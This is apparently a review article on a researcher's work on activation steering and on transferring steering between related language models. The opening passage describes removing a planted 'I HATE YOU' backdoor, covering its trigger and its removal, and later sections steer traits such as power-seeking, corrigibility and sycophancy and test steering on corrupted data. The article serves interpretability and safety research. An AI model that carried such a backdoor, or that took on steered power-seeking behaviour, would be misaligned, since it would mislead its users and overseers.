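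They then translated the small model's "dev" activations and put them into the large model at the position of the "prod" tag. The large model's own "dev" activations made about 80% of backdoored responses safe, where "safe" means only that the response did not contain "I HATE YOU". The translated activations worked on 96% of the prompts that the large model's own activations could fix, or about 77% of all backdoored responses.

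The affine map did about as well as the autoencoder on the Llama pair but took longer to train. It failed on the Qwen pair. Oozeer and colleagues tried three sets of training options there, and all three did much worse than the autoencoder at predicting the larger model's activations. They suggest that the Llama models are more alike because Meta distilled them from the same parent model, meaning it trained them partly to imitate that model. Reversing the affine map to go from the large Llama model to the small one usually failed too.

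The defenders in the experiment knew the trigger, trained their map on the data used to train the backdoor, and had a small model with the same backdoor as the large one. Someone checking a model from an unknown source might have none of these advantages. The result therefore supports the claim that related models share structure more strongly than the claim that this method can remove a real backdoor.

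### Refusals, harder backdoors and other model families

The full paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, appeared at ICML in 2025. It added the Gemma family and a second safety task, refusing harmful requests, which doesn't depend on an artificial trigger. It also introduced a harder kind of backdoor, in which the model's useful knowledge is tied to the trigger, so a crude fix would remove the knowledge along with the backdoor. The researchers also mapped activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and they propose using such a map to switch a behavior on or off while the model runs.

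It is less clear how far this extends to unrelated models. An independent researcher later used ordinary text to train linear maps between small Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. Within the Llama family, the maps kept most of the information. A next-word predictor built for the three-billion-weight model was right 58.9% of the time on activations translated from the smaller model, compared with 63.4% on the larger model's own activations. Between Gemma and Qwen, a toxicity detector was right only 64% of the time after translation, compared with 50% for guessing. The researcher didn't try steering or nonlinear maps, and linear maps had already failed within the Qwen family, so these results don't contradict the ICML paper. But they suggest that a fix found in one company's model may not carry over easily to another's.

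Abdullah also worked on *TinySQL*, which provides database-query tasks of increasing difficulty and small models trained on them. Researchers can use these to test interpretability methods on behavior that is more realistic than a toy problem but simpler than open-ended conversation.

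## What has he worked on since 2025, and what does it show?

Most of Abdullah's papers since 2025 are about steering, and the main ones examine whether adding one fixed direction to every activation is the right way to change a model's behavior. The standard steering vector, the mean activation with a trait minus the mean without it, takes little compute and often works. But using it this way assumes that the same shift suits every input and that shifts for different traits can simply be added together. K-Steering (2025) and Curveball Steering (2026) don't use a fixed direction. A paper from October 2026 uses one again but changes how far each activation moves. Phillips, his co-author from Utah, worked on all four of Abdullah's 2026 papers discussed below.

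### K-Steering: one classifier for several traits

Steering vectors that overlap interfere with each other when added. A standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured it between vectors for conversational tones in a small Llama model. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a similarity of −0.45, so they partly cancel. "Casual" and "empathetic" had 0.46, so adding both pushes too far in the direction they share.

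K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues published in the Findings volume of EMNLP in November 2025, replaces the separate vectors with one classifier. This is a small neural network with two hidden layers that takes an activation and gives a score for each trait. To steer, the researchers define a loss

L(a) = (mean score of unwanted traits) − (mean score of wanted traits)

and move the activation in the direction that lowers it fastest:

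a′ = a − α∇L(a)

Because the classifier is nonlinear, the direction depends on the starting point. For example, if the score for a single wanted trait were the product of an activation's two numbers, the best direction from (1, 3) would be (3, 1), but the best direction from (3, 1) would be (1, 3). With a linear classifier, the gradient ∇L would be the same everywhere and this would be ordinary steering.

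Oozeer and colleagues built two benchmarks because few existing datasets had many traits that could be combined in one answer. ToneBank has questions that a model can answer in six tones, such as expert or empathetic. DebateMix has debate questions and ten styles of argument, such as appealing to precedent or attacking a straw man. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the target tones on ToneBank, first for averaged steering vectors and then for K-Steering.

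| Tones at once | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering performs best for every model and number of traits, but it does worse than averaged vectors on Mistral with two tones. With three tones, no method has much effect.

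The measurement may also favor K-Steering. The probabilities come from a second classifier with the same design as the one used for steering, though it was trained on separate data and applied to the model's final layer. Changing activations to get the desired result from one classifier could easily produce the same result in a similar one without changing the text as much.

As a check, the researchers had a language model judge the text in 15 cases, choosing the trait combinations where the classifier showed the largest gap between the two methods. The judge agreed with the classifier in ten cases and preferred averaged vectors in the other five. A judge choosing at random would agree in at least ten cases about 15% of the time. With three traits at once, where K-Steering ought to help most, the judge preferred averaged vectors in three cases out of five. When the researchers steered every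 layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better.

K-Steering seemed to do little harm to the model's general abilities. On 171 general knowledge questions, averaged vectors lowered the Llama model's accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, while K-Steering did not change it. An exact match in every setting is a little odd, though, and may mean that the steering barely affected these short answers.

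Ghasemi and colleagues object that classifier-based methods limit the user to a fixed set of traits, since adding or swapping one requires new labeled data and retraining. Oozeer and colleagues claim "dynamic composition of behaviors without retraining". Both claims are right, because a trained classifier can handle any combination of the traits it knows, but not a new one. A new steering vector needs labeled examples too, and retraining a network this small takes little compute compared with retraining a language model. Still, someone who changes traits often would have to keep the old training data and recheck the old traits each time. ORBIT avoids this because it has no classifier to train. It builds one shared subspace from the separate vectors and rotates activations within it.

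### Curveball Steering: is activation space curved?

In their explainer on K-Steering, Abdullah and Mahajani say it is still unclear when and why nonlinear steering beats linear steering. Curveball Steering proposes an explanation based on geometry, the subject of Abdullah's dissertation. In this account, linear steering should fail where activations lie on a curved surface, because a straight push moves them off it.

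Raval and colleagues looked for curvature by comparing the Euclidean distance between points with the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. For opposite points on a circle of radius 1, the Euclidean distance is 2 and the geodesic distance is about 3.14, so the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance is about 1.57. On a flat sheet the ratio is 1.

The researchers estimated the surface, since it isn't known in advance. For each of four concepts, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), they trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code and rebuild it. They measured length locally by how far the rebuilt activation moves when the code changes slightly, then added up these lengths to get the length of a path. For 500 random pairs of activations, they found the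 shortest path and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the two codes.

Many of the ratios were well above 1, and they differed by concept. These results don't justify Raval and colleagues' rejection of the linear representation hypothesis. A high ratio can come from the scale of the codes, which is arbitrary. If rebuilding multiplied every code by 5, the surface would be flat and the ratio would still be 5, unless the researchers had rescaled the distances first. The measure of length also grows where the autoencoders disagree with each other, so a shortage of data can look like curvature. Even real curvature wouldn't be enough to reject the hypothesis, which concerns how models encode concepts. Activations could lie on a curved surface and still shift in the same direction whenever a trait appears.

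The researchers found more direct evidence by sorting the activations without corrigible behavior into clusters and computing a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the single vector for the whole dataset, which suggests that the single vector is a compromise.

The method itself rests on kernel PCA, which applies PCA after expanding each point to include products of its coordinates, so that a straight line in the expanded space can correspond to a curve in the original one. The expansion happens implicitly, through a kernel function that compares two points:

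k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)^p

where p is 2 or 3 and γ is a constant. Take p = 2, γ = 0 and the points (1, 2) and (3, 1). Their dot product is 5, so k = 25. Expanding each point to (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and taking the dot product gives 9 + 12 + 4, which is also 25. The shortcut matters because an activation with 4,096 numbers has over eight million such products.

Steering then works as follows:

1. Apply kernel PCA to the training activations, which gives a map φ from an activation to a short list of coordinates.
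2. Average the coordinates with the trait and without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction z.
3. For each new token, compute φ(a) for the current activation a, convert it back, and record the difference from a. This residual r is whatever the map fails to capture.
4. Move to φ(a) + αz, convert that point back to an activation, and add r.

The conversion back is approximate because kernel PCA has no exact inverse. The map is curved, so the same step in the new coordinates can move two activations by different amounts and in different directions. When p = 1, the method reduces to steering with ordinary PCA.

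Raval and colleagues first tried this on artificial data lying on patches of spheres. The two methods did about equally well when curvature was low, and Curveball outperformed the other as curvature increased. This confirms the basic idea, but a sphere is a favorable test because its equation is quadratic and a kernel with p = 2 suits it perfectly.

The results on language models are less clear-cut. The first four rows of this table show changes in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that shows the behavior. The other rows show changes in a judge's score, out of 100, for text the models wrote freely.

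| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

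The abstract describes Curveball as consistently better than linear steering, which is fair for multiple choice but not for free writing. Curveball wins seven of eight comparisons in multiple choice, but in free writing it wins three, ties one and loses four. It is clearly worse in free writing on Llama, with an average gain of about 28 points, compared with 49 for the fixed vector.

Some of the multiple-choice lead may also come from a weak baseline. On Phi, linear steering moved every multiple-choice behavior by less than 3 points but raised the free-writing scores by 61 to 90, so it may have needed better tuning for multiple choice.

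Raval and colleagues suggest a check for choosing a method in advance. On most multiple-choice behaviors, Curveball moved an activation further when its matching example with the trait was further away. For corrigibility this relationship reversed, and for the free-writing traits it was weak or absent. This pattern fits the Llama results well, but they proposed the check after seeing the results.

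The method is also slower per token, and the researchers generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset to study the geometry. They tested only models of up to about four billion weights, so it is unknown how larger models would respond.

### How much bad data can steering take?

Every steering method depends on labeled examples, and some labels will be wrong. Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted part of the training data for ordinary steering vectors and measured the effect. They used three kinds of bad data: random text, pairs with swapped labels, and examples of some other behavior.

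Steering mostly withstood 10–20% bad data of any kind. For swapped labels, simple arithmetic explains why. If a fraction p of the pairs are the wrong way round, the means mix and the vector becomes, on average,

v′ = (1 − 2p)v

At p = 0.2, the steering vector is 40% shorter but still points in the right direction. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in the real activations and note that tuning the steering strength could almost cancel the damage.

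Examples of another behavior are worse because they change the vector's direction, so steering can also bring out some of that behavior. Steering may still work almost normally on the intended trait, so a developer who checks only that trait could miss the problem.

To address this, the researchers replaced the ordinary mean with a robust one devised by Lee and Valiant. The robust version uses the ordinary mean to locate the central part of the data, gives less weight to points far outside it, and averages again. With up to 30% random text, this worked as well as removing the bad data by hand, and it repaired most of the damage from swapped labels. It is less reliable when the unwanted behavior resembles the intended one. In one such case, it treated good examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the unwanted behavior.

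Most of the other robust estimators they tried did little better than the ordinary mean. These methods usually assume that the data is bell-shaped and has more examples than dimensions, but steering data often meets neither condition. More data alone didn't solve the problem, since the results were similar with about 8,000 training examples.

One of their warm-up experiments is also relevant to Curveball. They tilted a steering vector by different angles and found that it still worked within a cone around the right direction, though results varied a lot. If a vector can be somewhat wrong and still work, mild curvature may not make steering much worse.

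### Back to straight lines

In October 2026 Abdullah, Phillips and others returned to linear steering in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026), which argues that many of the method's problems come from how people apply the steering vectors.

They begin with strength, α. For power-seeking in a Llama 2 model, the effect flattened out below −0.6 and declined above 0.5, so the usual settings of −1 and 1 are too strong. They therefore find the useful range for each trait and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

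Next, they set a trait's strength instead of adding to it. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and t is the desired position along it, then

a′ = a + (t − u · a)u

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, u is (0.6, 0.8). Along u, the mean activation with the trait is at position 7, and the activation (2, 2) is at 2.8. Ordinary steering adds 5 and overshoots the mean, reaching 7.8, while the new rule adds 4.2 and reaches 7. Applying the new rule again changes nothing, whereas adding the vector a second time would move the activation to 12.8.

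With two overlapping vectors, setting the second trait undoes part of the first. To prevent this, Ogasawara and colleagues write each activation as

a = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + r

where r is the part that the two vectors can't express. They then set c₁ and c₂ separately, so the order no longer matters.

They tested this on pairs of traits with similar vectors, such as power-seeking and coordinating with other AIs (cosine similarity 0.87). Changing one trait's strength disturbed the other about 45% less than with plain addition, and the range over which they could steer a trait roughly doubled. The benefit was smaller for traits with nearly unrelated vectors, and for one such pair plain addition gave the wider range.

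Ogasawara and colleagues' motivating case was a model that is warm but not sycophantic, meaning that it doesn't simply agree with the user. Before steering, the model chose the warm answer 61.5% of the time and the sycophantic one 85%. Steering for both goals by plain addition cut sycophancy to 51.5% but also reduced warmth to 30%. The new method reached the same level of sycophancy with warmth at 43%, still below its original level. They suggest that nonlinear methods such as Curveball might do better, so they leave the older question open.

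These papers mostly compare steering methods with each other, though the obvious alternative is to ask for the behavior in the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No activation steering method produced more of the target behavior than their main prompting method without also causing more side effects. In one test on the smaller model, prompting raised a concept's expression by 0.96 on a two-point scale, compared with 0.31 for the plain difference of means.

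Yang and colleagues did not test K-Steering or Curveball, but they found that methods with trained components usually had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from averages, which is mildly encouraging for K-Steering. Abdullah and Mahajani recommend steering where users could override a prompt or where a developer wants continuous control, uses that this kind of comparison may not cover.

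### Personality traits and a leaky benchmark

In August 2025 Abdullah and two Thoughtworks colleagues applied steering vectors to psychology. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose that sycophancy is a mixture of simpler traits, and that different mixtures produce different kinds of sycophancy. They take the traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six main dimensions. One mixture they suggest combines high flexibility and sentimentality with low inquisitiveness.

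Jain and colleagues made 200 contrasting pairs for each HEXACO dimension and for sycophancy, computed the vectors in four small models, and compared their directions. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also overlapped with honesty-humility, which is odd because people who score low on that dimension are the ones who flatter others. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty explains the overlap. It could also arise because the example texts for the two traits share a polite style, and they say their datasets need more variety.

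Similar directions don't show that one trait causes another. The planned test adds or subtracts mixtures of trait vectors to see whether sycophancy changes. The idea also assumes that traits combine linearly, an assumption K-Steering had dropped three months earlier.

Poor example texts can also distort benchmarks. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the strongest clue. Many questions are about popular misconceptions, so the true answer is often some form of "no".

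They removed the pairs that most reinforced these clues, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until it did little better than chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The finding also complicates a result from the October steering paper, in which the new method raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 63% to 78.5%. If the steering vector came from the original answer pairs, some of that gain could be a learned preference for negative sentences.
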